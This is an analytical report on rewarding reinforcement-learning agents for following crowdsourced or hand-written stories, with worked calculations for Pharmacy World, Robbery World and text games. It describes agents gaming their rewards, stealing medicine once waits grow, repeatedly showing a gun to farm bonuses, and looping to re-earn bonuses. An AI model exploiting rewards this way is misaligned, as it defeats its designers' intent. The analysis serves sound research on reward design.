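With b = 5, buying is worth 23, which is 9 more than stealing. If there is a queue at the bank, each step of waiting reduces the value of buying by 1 but doesn't affect the value of stealing. Once the queue adds more than 9 steps, the robot steals again, even though the stories and bonuses are the same.

The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) likewise explains that the robot in the pharmacy test went to the bank because the reward for the correct route outweighed the drawback of taking longer.

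A wait at the pharmacy is more likely to lead to theft than a wait at the bank. Suppose the robot has withdrawn the money and handed over the prescription, and must wait its turn to pay. It keeps the two bonuses it has already earned whatever it does next, so taking the medicine without paying avoids the wait and loses only the third bonus. That route also has 12 steps, and with b = 5 it is worth 8 + 10 = 18. Paying is worth 23 minus the length of the wait, so theft becomes the better choice after 5 steps of waiting instead of 9.

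| Bonus per event (b) | Stealing | Buying, no queue | Longest wait at the bank before theft wins | Longest wait to pay before theft wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | theft always wins | theft always wins |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 (a tie) | 0 (a tie) |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 14 | 38 | 24 | 10 |

The robot that goes to the bank before stealing does worse on the original task than the one that simply steals. It takes 12 steps instead of 6 and still doesn't pay. It goes to the bank only for the bonus learned from the stories.

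The bonus still ahead of an agent keeps it following the story, so a designer could put more of the bonus at the end. If paying earned the whole 15 and the other two events nothing, a robot that stole at the last moment would have only 8, and a robot would stay honest through as long a wait to pay as a wait at the bank. Harrison and Riedl's graph has some of this protection, since going home is also a story event. If going home counts only after a purchase, an agent that steals at the counter loses two bonuses, worth at most 22 together. That is at most half the difference between the buyer and the thief at the start of the trip, which is 44 or more.

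The tree itself gives some protection, because a robot that misses one event earns no bonus for the events that depend on it. Suppose the toy robot can also rob the bank and pay for the medicine with stolen cash, in the same 12 steps. Robbing the bank is not withdrawing money, so the robot stays at the root of the tree and earns no bonus for handing over the prescription or paying. This route is worth 8, less than stealing the medicine directly. With three independent bonuses and no tree, the bank robber would keep two of them and earn 18, and robbery would become the best policy if the queue at the bank took more than 5 steps.

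### Choosing the size of the bonus

The break-even value of b depends on the map as well as the stories. If all distances in the toy example double, stealing takes 12 steps and buying takes 24. Buying must then make up 12 points instead of 6, so b must exceed 4. With b = 3, a robot that learned from the same stories would buy the medicine in the original town but steal it in the larger one.

Harrison and Riedl ran into this problem. They say they know of no definitive way to assign reward values, because the agent's behavior is highly sensitive to its environment, and that whoever sets up the agent must choose a base reward that suits the environment. They chose 10 because it produced acceptable policies in Pharmacy World. They think this value probably would not work in other domains, and they leave a method for setting it automatically to future work.

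In the toy example, b = 50 would keep the robot from stealing even with a queue of 144 steps at the bank. But the bonus applies to every story event, including those that contribute nothing to the errand. Suppose the stories have an optional event in which the customer asks the pharmacist for advice, and this adds 4 steps. At b = 3 the robot skips it. At b = 5 the robot asks for advice on every trip, even when it doesn't need any, because the bonus is 1 more than the penalty for the extra steps. At b = 50 it would walk 49 steps out of its way for an event like this.

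Weighting by importance reduces the problem, since optional events occur in fewer stories and so earn less, but does not remove it. With a base reward of 10, an optional event that occurs in half of the stories still earns 5. A designer who wants an agent that neither steals nor adds needless steps to its errand has to find a base reward that prevents both, and the right range may shift or disappear when the environment changes. Separate weights for paying and for asking advice would be easier to get right, but then somebody has to decide by hand which events matter, which the stories were supposed to make unnecessary.

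### "Extreme circumstances"

Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that the agent may still do what the bonus is meant to prevent. They call this "psychotic-appearing behavior" and give the example of stealing the drugs instead of buying them. In the abstract of their Georgia Tech paper, they write that a reward signal made from stories prevents such behavior, but they qualify this claim in the paper itself. In a passage that Vice quotes, they write that even with an agent trained this way, "it is possible that extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior". In another passage, quoted in The Next Web's *Researchers are teaching robots to be good* (2016), they write that an AI that has adopted a culture's values will try to avoid such behavior "except under the most extreme circumstances".

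*Towards Learning From Stories* presents the agent's ability to leave the story as an advantage. Harrison and Riedl write that their reward function guides the agent but lets it depart from the plot graph in extreme situations, and that reinforcement learning lets it depart when this is a more efficient way to reach a goal. An agent that could only follow its stories would be stuck if the bank were closed. But the same ability makes theft possible, because in both cases the agent leaves the story when staying would lose it more reward than the bonuses add.

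The word "extreme" promises more than this arithmetic can deliver. In the toy example with b = 5, a wait of 6 steps to pay is extreme enough. Most people would put up with a slow line at the pharmacy, and many would forgive someone who broke in to save a life. The robot's threshold counts steps and bonuses, and nothing in it separates an emergency from a busy afternoon. A larger bonus moves the threshold without making it any better at telling the two apart. (Whether an agent with such a threshold has learned a value at all is a separate matter.)

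Sometimes, too, no bonus is large enough to prevent theft, and Harrison and Riedl designed Pharmacy World to avoid one such case. Without the weak drugs, an agent that failed both examinations would have no legal way to finish. It could either wander forever at −1 per step or steal. Neither choice would earn the bonuses for buying medicine and going home with it, so stealing would be optimal whether the base reward was 10 or 10,000. Each examination fails a quarter of the time, so an agent that tried both would fail both on one trip in sixteen.

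## Robbery World: a bank robbery learned from sixty crowdsourced stories

Harrison and Riedl wrote the plot graph for Pharmacy World by hand. For *Learning From Stories*, which they published in October 2016, they started from 60 short accounts of a bank robbery written by crowd workers, taken from the collection behind *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*. The workers had two named characters to write about, John the bank robber and Sally the teller. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, Sally gives it to him, and John leaves. Sally then calls the police, who catch him, and a court convicts him of robbery.

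Harrison and Riedl also differ in purpose. They want people who can't program to be able to create video game characters that act out a scene believably, so the agent in this experiment is supposed to rob the bank.

### Three characters and one policy

Robbery World has two places, inside and outside the bank. John starts outside and Sally inside, and the police are somewhere else until they arrive. The characters can move, give and take things, show or draw a gun, shoot one another, open the cash register, and put the money in the register or a bag. Sally can also press the alarm or call the police, and the police can make arrests. There are 97 actions, and only one can happen at a time. An episode ends when John leaves the bank with the money, when the police arrest him, or when he dies.

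A single policy chooses the actions of all three characters, so the agent is more like the scene's director than the robber. Sally hands over the money when that leads to more reward for the agent, whether or not John has a gun.

Harrison and Riedl suggest that the same policy could later run a game with a person playing one of the characters, because it should have a response to anything the player does. But the policy learned its responses while controlling every character. If its best next action is for Sally to hand over the money, and a person playing Sally refuses, the policy cannot carry out that action.

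### Matching actions to events

Cleaning the 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only in the order of their events. At this stage, an event is a cluster of sentences, such as different ways of writing that John showed Sally his gun. Each action in Robbery World has a short English label, and Quixote has to match these labels to the clusters.

It does this with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Quixote adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence or label. It then compares the sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity of an event E to an action A is the average over the n sentences e in the event's cluster:

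sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A)

An action matches an event if this number is above a threshold the designer chooses. Several actions can match the same event, and one action can match several events. If no action matches an event, Quixote deletes that event from every plot. Plots that differed only in the deleted events become identical, so the corpus becomes much smaller.

| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the trajectory tree |
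|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 |

Harrison and Riedl see this as some evidence, though not proof, that the method can handle large collections of plots. But the trees are small partly because much of the story is missing. At 0.8, none of the police's actions matches an event, and the three remaining plots have at most nine events each.

Adding up word vectors also discards word order. "John gives Sally the bag" and "Sally gives John the bag" have the same sum, so the formula gives them the same similarity to every event. Since the workers had to use names instead of pronouns, many sentences about different things share the words "John" and "Sally".

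A simplified calculation, not taken from any paper, shows how much the names can contribute. Suppose all word vectors have the same length and the vectors of different words are at right angles. "John sees Sally" and "John shoots Sally" share two of their three words, so their cosine similarity is 2/3, about 0.67. They would therefore match at a threshold of 0.6, even with the two verbs treated as unrelated.

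### From a quick arrest to a robbery

Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without stories, using two simple rewards. One rewards the agent for reaching any ending. The best policy is to have the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he takes anything. The other rewards the agent only if John leaves with the money. With this reward, John walks in, opens the cash register, takes the money and walks out, without interacting with Sally or the police.

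The reward learned from stories replaces these two. An action that completes the next event in the tree earns 2 times its similarity to that event, and every other action earns −1. Harrison and Riedl chose these values because they gave acceptable results. The agent learns by Q-learning over 500,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, and at first it chooses a random action 80 percent of the time.

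Without the story bonuses, this reward would be −1 for every action until the episode ends. The agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible, so it would again have the police arrest John at once. The bonuses therefore change the optimal policy relative to that baseline.

Harrison and Riedl trained four policies on the stories:

| How actions match events | What the agent does |
|---|---|
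| Matches chosen by hand | acts out a plot from the corpus |
| Threshold 0.8 | acts out a robbery without the police |
| Threshold 0.7 | behaves much as it does with the hand-chosen matches |
| Threshold 0.6 | completes many events by having John show Sally the gun |

At 0.7, Quixote found no matching event for two of the actions, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. Both therefore earned −1, but reinforcement learning still led the agent to include them, presumably because it needed them to reach later events that did earn a bonus. Harrison and Riedl wanted the agent to fill gaps this way because people who write stories don't know how the agent's world works.

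### How little consistency demands

Harrison and Riedl call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot in the corpus used to train it. All four story-trained policies are consistent. The two policies trained on the simple rewards are not. One skips everything that should come before the arrest. In the other, John never deals with Sally or the police, though he does in every story.

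This is a weak test, because the trajectory tree contains only plots from the corpus and the agent can advance only by completing the next event. Any agent that gets from the root to a leaf has followed a plot, so the test mainly checks whether the bonuses were large enough for the agent to reach a leaf.

They need not be. Suppose the agent can end the episode immediately with an ordinary action, for −1, or carry on to a final event that matches exactly and also ends the episode. (This example, too, is invented.) If two ordinary actions must come before that event, carrying on is worth

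−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = −0.28

and the agent completes the story. If three must come first, carrying on is worth −1.25 and the agent stops early. A base reward of 2 is therefore small enough that an agent could fail the test where events are far apart, and the four policies did at least pass it.

But they didn't all pass the same test, because each threshold leaves a different corpus. At 0.8, the agent only had to follow one of three plots that no longer included the police. Harrison and Riedl, by contrast, assumed perfect matches when they judged the quick arrest.

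Actions between events don't affect consistency either. The policy at 0.7 is consistent even though some of its actions match no event. It would remain consistent if John fired his gun between two events, as long as no event matched the shot, although the −1 for an extra action discourages this.

Consistency also does not guarantee a believable scene, which was the original aim. Harrison and Riedl report no ratings from players or viewers. They concede that most people would probably find the behavior at 0.6 unnatural, though that policy is consistent too.

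### What discounting adds

In Pharmacy World, which had no discounting, the story bonus was a difference of potentials until the episode ended, so it did not change the ranking of routes through the same events. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bonus can change that ranking too.

An event with similarity sim earns 2 × sim instead of the ordinary reward of −1. The bonus is again the difference, 2 × sim + 1, which is 3 for an exact match. Let Φ be the sum of the bonuses on the path to the agent's position in the tree.

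This requires every action that matches a given event to be equally similar to it. If showing a gun matches an event at 0.9 and showing a revolver matches it at 0.7, the agent can reach the same node with two different totals. The node would then need two different potentials, so the bonus would not be a difference of potentials even without discounting.

If the similarities are equal, the bonus on each step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and it splits into two parts:

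Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a rearranged version of this identity to study potential-based shaping in mazes. This report's application of the identity to Robbery World does not come from any paper.

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. The other part is zero when γ is 1. When γ is 0.9, it equals a tenth of the new potential at every step, so it rewards an agent for getting far into its story early.

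Take two routes of six steps that end in the same place and complete the same two events, both exact matches. One completes them on its first two steps and the other on its last two. Without discounting, each earns a total bonus of 6. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals differ:

| | Events on steps 1 and 2 | Events on steps 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based part | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Additional part | 2.51 | 0.55 |
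| Total story bonus | 5.70 | 3.74 |

The agent now prefers the route with the early events, and would still prefer it if the rest of the trip were longer and the route took ten steps instead of six. Under the reward of −1 per step alone, the six-step route would be better, so the bonus has changed the optimal policy without adding or removing any story events.

An end potential of zero, which Grześ recommends for potential-based shaping, would not be enough to correct this. It would deduct the agent's bonuses on the last step, but discounting makes a later deduction count for less. If the agent receives a bonus of 3 on the first step and loses it on the sixth, the deduction is worth only 1.77, so the agent keeps 1.23. Potential-based shaping leaves nothing over because it gives only 2.7 at the start and then deducts 0.3 on every step until the final deduction of 3.

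An agent that has completed its last event can't collect extra reward by waiting. Φ doesn't change while the agent waits, so the potential-based part subtracts the same tenth of Φ that the additional part adds, and the agent earns only the ordinary −1.

While events remain, however, the agent may have a reason to delay the ending. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that bonuses on every step can favor longer episodes in tasks that end. In Robbery World, the episode ends when John leaves with the money. Suppose leaving is an exact match worth 2, and the agent could first complete two other exact matches. Completing them and then leaving is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, compared with 2 for leaving immediately, so the agent does better to keep John in the bank until both are complete. Harrison and Riedl want this delay when the two events belong in a robbery.

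### Showing the gun again and again

At a threshold of 0.6, some of those extra events are illusory. Harrison and Riedl's example is "John sees Sally". Robbery World has no reasonable action for this event, but Quixote must accept any action whose similarity to the event is above the threshold. In the policy it learned, John earns the rewards for many different events by showing Sally the gun.

The trajectory tree stops the agent from earning a reward twice for the same event. But if the next event in the tree also matches showing the gun, John can show it again and the agent earns another reward.

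Even the weakest match at this threshold earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In an invented example, let one branch of the tree offer five such matches in a row and another offer two exact matches, with the episode ending after each branch. Their discounted rewards are

- five weak matches: 1.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 4.91
- two exact matches: 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8

and the agent chooses the five weak matches. Four would be enough, at 4.13. If the agent needed three ordinary actions to end the episode after the exact matches, that branch would be worth only 1.60.

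Scaling the reward by similarity does too little to prevent the agent from showing the gun repeatedly. The weakest match earns 60 percent as much as a perfect one, while an ordinary action earns −1. More training wouldn't help, because repeating the action is the optimal policy for this reward.

Later research has found similar errors in newer systems. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose rewards came from vision-language models, which compare images or video with text. They took recordings that matched their instructions and altered either the recording or the instruction, for instance by swapping the order of two tasks, removing one or negating the instruction. The models still gave the mismatched pairs high cosine similarities. In a separate comparison, false matches reduced the agents' final scores more than missed matches did.

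Robbery World fits this pattern. At a threshold of 0.8, missed matches removed the police but left a coherent robbery, while at 0.6, false matches led to behavior that Harrison and Riedl call erratic. The experiment had only one policy at each threshold, so it can't show how general the difference is.

Choosing a better threshold is difficult in principle. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) point out that even a short instruction such as "cut down the tree" combines an action with an object, and an agent's behavior can match one without the other. A middle score may therefore mean that the agent did only part of what the text describes, or that the model misjudged a correct action. They conclude that no uniform threshold can separate the two cases.

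They also describe rewards for following language instructions in a potential-based form, which should leave the optimal policy unchanged. But in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with these rewards learned more slowly than agents that explored well without them. Quixote's bonus is not potential-based, so a false match can change what the agent eventually does as well as how quickly it learns.

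A threshold of 0.7 worked in Robbery World, but Harrison and Riedl could compare the result with a policy trained on hand-chosen matches. A designer who had only the consistency test could not have chosen among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, because the test gave the same result for all three.

### The conventional way to rob a bank

Except for the failure at 0.6, the stories changed the optimal policy in the direction Harrison and Riedl wanted. A robber who empties the register while the teller does nothing makes a poor scene, but he threatens nobody, whereas the robber in the sample story shows Sally a gun and demands the money.

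The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* quotes Riedl and Harrison listing "examples of proper and improper behavior" among the things that stories encode. Georgia Tech explains that Quixote learns to act like a story's protagonist and not its antagonist, but this does little to prevent improper behavior when the protagonist is a bank robber.

Robbery World rewards any character's action that completes the next event, regardless of who the protagonist is, so John can earn the reward by showing his gun and Sally can earn it by calling the police. The stories therefore teach the agent how people expect a bank robbery to go, and a policy can match them perfectly without producing good conduct. John's arrest is another event worth a reward of up to 2 to the agent, though a reader may take it as a sign that he did wrong.

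## Story Shaping: one example story in text games

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses only one story, whereas Robbery World was built on sixty. Riedl worked on this method too, and like Quixote, it aims to reward an agent for how it does a task as well as for finishing it.

"Story Shaping" tests its method in text games, where the player reads a description of a place and types short commands such as "go east". In the game *9:05*, the player wakes up at home and wins by getting to work. The example story for this game is one sentence in which somebody gets up, eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and starts work.

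### From a story to a list of facts

A program works out who does what in each sentence and stores the result as triples of subject, relation and object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩. A set of such triples is called a knowledge graph.

The graph leaves out the order of events because the person telling the story may not know the game. Some events may have to happen in a different order, and others may be impossible. The agent finds out which by trial and error. Without a fixed order, each fact counts separately, which makes the graph much looser than Quixote's trajectory tree, where an agent that skips one event can't earn the bonuses that come after it.

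While it plays, the agent builds a second knowledge graph of what it knows about the game. Peng and colleagues used two existing agents that do this, Q*BERT for games about everyday errands and KG-A2C for a role-playing game. KG-A2C, described in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020), extracts facts with a general tool for finding relations in text and a few extra rules. Q*BERT, described in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020), has a language model answer questions about each scene, such as where the player is and what they are carrying.

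The agent's reward at each step is

r′ = r + α × rˢ + β × rᵉ

where r is the game score, which is the task reward here, rˢ is the story bonus, rᵉ is a bonus for exploration, and α and β are weights. The story bonus is

rˢ = n × ρ

where n is the number of facts newly added to the agent's graph that also appear in the story's graph, and ρ is a fixed positive number. If the story mentions drinking coffee and the agent drinks some, it earns αρ on top of the game score.

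The exploration bonus counts new facts of any kind. To prevent reward loops, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, who devised the bonus, count a fact only if it has never been in the agent's graph, in this episode or an earlier one. Under this definition, the bonus runs out during training. It can influence which policy the agent finds, but once there is nothing left to discover, it doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

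### Is the story bonus a difference of potentials?

The analysis here is again not from any paper. Suppose that each fact in the story can earn its bonus only once per episode, and let m be the number of facts the agent has earned so far. With the potential

Φ = αρ × m

the weighted story bonus on every step is Φ(after) − Φ(before), as it was for Quixote. That is potential-based shaping only without discounting, and the appendix to *Story Shaping* gives a discount factor of 0.9. The agent also keeps its bonuses when the game ends. Either difference is enough to lose the guarantee of policy invariance.

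A fact may be able to earn its bonus more than once, because an agent's graph loses facts as well as gaining them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues print a sample run of the game *Zork* in which the player walks from the west side of a house to the north side, and the fact giving the player's location as the west side disappears from the graph. An agent that leaves the kitchen and comes back would therefore add ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩ a second time.

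Peng and colleagues write that they count only new facts added "during the current round of the game". If a round is a whole game, the second visit earns nothing. If it is a single turn, the agent earns a bonus each time it comes back and loses nothing when it leaves, which is the flaw that had Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle riding in circles. With αρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, stepping out of the kitchen and back in forever would be worth

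0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

A win gives 5 points. If the win is two moves away, it is worth 4.5, so going in and out of the kitchen would be better than winning.

The experiments show no sign of such a loop. Games could last up to 50 steps, and the story-trained agents finished in 12 to 19 on average. But this doesn't settle what "round" means. The weights may have been too small to cause a loop (the list of training settings has no values for α, β or ρ), and the story for *9:05* is mostly about actions. A fact such as having eaten a Pop-Tart stays true, so the agent can't undo it and earn the reward again.

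### The same score by a longer route

Peng and colleagues compared Q*BERT with and without a story in three games, using 20 test runs for each agent. The games were *9:05* and two they wrote themselves. In Shopping, the player has to buy clothes, and in See Doctor, a sick player has to get medicine.

| Game | Story | Average steps | Win rate | Average game score | Average "commonsense score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
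| *9:05* | yes | 16.30 | 100% | 5.00 | 3.90 of 4 |
| *9:05* | no | 7.25 | 100% | 5.00 | 0.40 of 4 |
| Shopping | yes | 12.35 | 100% | 5.00 | 3.70 of 4 |
| Shopping | no | 6.30 | 100% | 5.00 | 0.90 of 4 |
| See Doctor | yes | 19.15 | 95% | 4.75 | 6.70 of 8 |
| See Doctor | no | 14.30 | 95% | 4.75 | 0.70 of 8 |

The story did not change how often the agent won or how much it scored, but it made the agent take longer. Peng and colleagues conclude from the last column that the agent expresses common sense and social norms better. However, they define the score in that column as the total intrinsic reward in a test game, which is the bonus itself. Their appendix describes it slightly differently, as points they set by hand for particular events, but these are the events in the example stories. In *9:05* the agent gets 2 points for the shower and 2 for the Pop-Tart, so a score of 3.90 shows that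 it learned to do what it was rewarded for.

See Doctor shows how far this can be from common sense. In its story, the narrator has a cold, drinks hot water and takes a shower, but doesn't get better and goes to the hospital for a prescription. The commonsense score gives 2 points each for the water, the shower, the doctor and the prescription, so the agent's average of 6.70 means it completed 3.35 of the four events per game. Even if it always saw the doctor and got the prescription, it must also have used an average of 1.35 of the two remedies that hadn't helped the narrator.

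The only independent evidence comes from people. Peng and colleagues recruited 30 participants, most of them new to text games, and showed them a transcript from each agent. At least ten people rated each pair. Asked which transcript showed more common sense, they answered:

| Game | With story | Without story | Tie | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 63.63% | 9.09% | 27.27% | p < 0.05 |
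| Shopping | 66.67% | 8.33% | 25.00% | p < 0.01 |
| See Doctor | 53.85% | 23.08% | 23.08% | not significant |

These percentages are consistent with only 11, 12 and 13 ratings, with the story-trained agent ahead by 7 to 1, 8 to 1 and 7 to 3. An exact two-sided sign test on those counts, which Peng and colleagues did not report, gives p-values of about 0.07, 0.04 and 0.34. The ratings favor the story-trained agent in all three games, but only the Shopping result passes the usual 0.05 threshold on this stricter test.

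The transcripts may have made See Doctor harder to judge. In the survey's sample, both agents see the doctor before buying medicine, and one also drinks hot water and takes a prescription. The average agent without a story behaved less sensibly, since its score of 0.70 means it visited the doctor in at most about a third of its games.

Participants also said which transcript made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did. Neither agent did significantly better on this question in any game, and some people preferred the agent without a story because its route was shorter.

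### Choosing among tied policies

In Pharmacy World the agent lost a point for every step, so doing the errand honestly reduced its task reward. These text games give 5 points for a win however long it takes, within the limit. Going straight to work and eating breakfast first both score 5, so both are optimal by the game score, as are many other ways of spending the morning. Any positive story bonus then makes breakfast the better choice without lowering the agent's game score.

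Policy invariance does not strictly hold here, because skipping breakfast was optimal before the bonus and isn't afterwards. The set of optimal policies has become smaller, but every policy still in it was optimal before, so the agent earns as much task reward as it could without the story. That would be enough of a guarantee for many designers. Potential-based shaping leaves tied actions tied, so a designer who wants a story to break ties has to use a bonus that the theorem doesn't cover.

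The story bonus must also not exceed the reward for winning. Suppose a win gives a reward of 5, anything else gives 0, and nothing in the game is random. A total story bonus below 5 is then safe, because an agent that gave up the win would end with less than 5. A larger total is safe only if the agent can collect it and still win. If coffee used up the money for the medicine in a version of See Doctor, and a story gave a bonus of 6 for drinking coffee, the agent would drink the coffee and stay ill.

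Peng and colleagues chose games without such conflicts. They describe the showers, meals and other extras in *9:05* as optional actions that have no effect on the outcome. The identical win rates and scores are therefore less impressive than they look, because a story could hardly have lowered them unless the agent ran out of time or failed to learn. The games were a fair test of whether one story can select a particular way of winning, but a poor test of whether it can generally do so without lowering win rates or scores.

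And the tie exists only if time is free. During training it wasn't, because the discount factor was 0.9. A win after N steps was then worth 5 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹. Putting the average numbers of steps into this formula gives a rough idea of what the longer routes cost (the calculation is not in the paper):

| Game | Win without story | Win with story | Discounted task reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 2.59 | 1.00 | 61% |
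| Shopping | 2.86 | 1.51 | 47% |
| See Doctor | 1.23 | 0.74 | 40% |

The two routes were therefore not tied under the discounted reward the agents learned from, and the story-trained agents gave up around half the value of winning. If the discount factor is there because the player should get to work early, the story made the agent worse at its task. If it is there only to help the agent learn, the undiscounted score is the right measure and the agent lost nothing. Peng and colleagues report only undiscounted scores, which suggests the second view.

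How a designer accounts for time also determines how large the bonus has to be. In an invented version of *9:05*, the short route takes 7 steps and the long one takes 16, with story facts on the fourth and eighth steps. A win is worth 5 and each fact earns a bonus of b.

| Cost of time | Short route | Long route before bonus | Long route wins if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | 0 |
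| γ = 0.99 | 4.71 | 4.30 | 0.21 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.66 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| −1 per step, γ = 1 | −2 | −11 | 4.5 |

The first row is the only one where the designer can choose b without knowing how long breakfast takes. In the other rows, the bonus has to be large enough to make up for the agent's time on the particular map, as in Pharmacy World.

### Thieves, thugs and accidents

For the role-playing game, Peng and colleagues wrote stories for four characters in LIGHT, a platform for fantasy text games. The player wins by reaching a meadow. The adventurer collects weapons and empties a dungeon of its treasure, the thief steals gold from a manor and a sermon hall, and the bum takes the donations from the town square because that takes the least effort. The thug finds and kills a watchmaker who cheated him.

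Another 29 participants read a character's name and two transcripts, one from an agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on another's. They picked the right transcript 58 percent of the time for the thief, 63 percent for the adventurer, 65 percent for the bum and 73 percent for the thug. They picked the wrong one between 12 and 24 percent of the time, and otherwise said they couldn't tell. The difference between right and wrong picks was significant for all four characters. Every agent reached the meadow in every test.

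The game score is 5 at the meadow whether the watchmaker is alive or dead, so killing him is also part of an optimal policy by that score. A bonus that only chooses among tied policies preserves the task reward but doesn't protect anything that reward leaves out, including the watchmaker.

Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write stories from a description of the game. The stories mentioned things that the games don't contain, such as coffee in *9:05*, but agents trained on them still finished every test. Another 34 participants compared these agents with agents that had no story. They preferred the ChatGPT-trained agent for common sense by 71 to 14 percent in *9:05*, 63 to 25 in Shopping and 83 to 17 for the adventurer, and all three differences were significant. For the thief, the difference of 57 to 29 percent was not significant.

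The results also include a thug, with 65 to 12 percent, but according to the appendix, ChatGPT would not write about violence and so produced no thug story. It did produce one for the bum, who is missing from the results, so the thug row may be mislabeled. ChatGPT also produced a story for the thief, recommending the sack of gold and the gold bars. The later steps of the method would not have blocked a violent story, as the hand-written one for the thug shows.

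In *Thespian*, a later paper from the same group, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) trained agents to play a thief or an adventurer, using hand-set rewards that they call equivalent to Story Shaping. Reaching the final room earned less than any action that suited the character. An agent trained only as a thief took 93 percent of the thief's opportunities and 4 percent of the adventurer's. Because most of the reward came from acting in character, there was hardly an original optimal policy left to preserve.

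*A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2024) prints longer stories, each next to a list of the actions that earned a reward. The paper is inconsistent about whether a program derived these lists from the stories or people wrote them. In one story, a thief kills a fisherman for a pearl and stabs a graveyard keeper in the back, and the list includes hitting each of them. The thief also keeps away from a priest because a knight is nearby, but no reward corresponds to that. In another, a hoarder steps on a bug by accident, and the list includes hitting the bug. A list of things that happened can't show what a character avoided or regretted, or did without meaning to.

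More recent studies of character in text games have moved away from story bonuses. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tested language models in three investigation games with the same structure but different plots: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. The models received no reward for following a story, but over 1,890 sessions the plot still explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often they read, talked and ran tests as the personality in their instructions did. They talked most in the disease game, although for two of the three models, talking more in that game was associated with less success.

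Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, trained a classifier to predict whether an action fits a personality trait, and added its output to the agent's own estimate of the action's value. Over 15 adventure games, agents steered towards openness to experience scored 6.5 on average, agents steered away from it scored 4.4, and unsteered agents scored 5.6. These games give points for exploring, so making a character more or less curious also changes its score.

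## A classifier trained on a children's comic, used to re-rank actions

Quixote and Story Shaping need a story about the agent's specific task. Pharmacy stories are of little use to an agent in a post office, so somebody has to write or collect new ones for each situation. To avoid this, Harrison and Riedl later worked with Md Sultan Al Nahian and Spencer Frazier to replace the sequence of events with a classifier that takes a short description of a single action and estimates whether it is acceptable.

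The program is a text classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so each action is already labeled bad or good by who does it. The four researchers presented the idea in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), where they trained several models on the strip.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) report that the classifier was up to 90 percent accurate on the comic, and 83 and 85 percent accurate on two other collections of text. Accuracy may be higher on the comic partly because the classifier learned the wording used to describe each boy as well as what the boys do.

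Such a classifier can work wherever actions have descriptions, but it doesn't account for the order of events. In a plot graph, a customer leaves with the medicine only after paying. A classifier given only "he took the medicine" can't distinguish a customer from a thief. It also reduces every norm to one verdict. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds pictures and a second task, identifying the social principle that an action follows or violates.

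### Adding a score or re-ranking the actions

One way to use the classifier is to have it score the description of each action the agent takes, then add a multiple of that score to the task reward. This changes the agent's objective. The extra reward depends on the action and is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. There is also no trajectory tree to stop the agent from earning the extra reward repeatedly. If a polite remark earns 0.2 each time and γ is 0.9, making polite remarks forever has a discounted return of 2, so an agent whose task reward is 1 would never finish the task.

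Policy shaping does not change the task reward. The agent learns from that reward and scores each action. The classifier then evaluates a description of each action, a formula combines its output with the agent's score, and the agent chooses from the new ranking. The optimal policy for the task is therefore unchanged, but the agent no longer follows it.

Re-ranking can stop an agent from ever finishing its task, as the invented pharmacy task shows (the calculation does not come from any paper). Suppose the robot has learned from the task reward alone to go straight to the pharmacy and steal. It arrives without money, and the classifier now rules out theft. By the learned values, stealing is worth 9, asking the pharmacist the time is worth 8.1, and going to the bank is worth 7.29. Asking the time ranks second because it takes one step and, when the values were learned, the robot could steal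 afterwards. The robot therefore asks the time. On the next step, the classifier rules out theft again and the values are the same, so the robot keeps asking the time and never comes home.

The learned values are based on the robot stealing, which the re-ranking never allows. If the robot had learned with the classifier switched on, from the actions it actually took, it could have found out that going to the pharmacy without money is pointless. It would then go to the bank first and earn 6.56, the most it can get without stealing.

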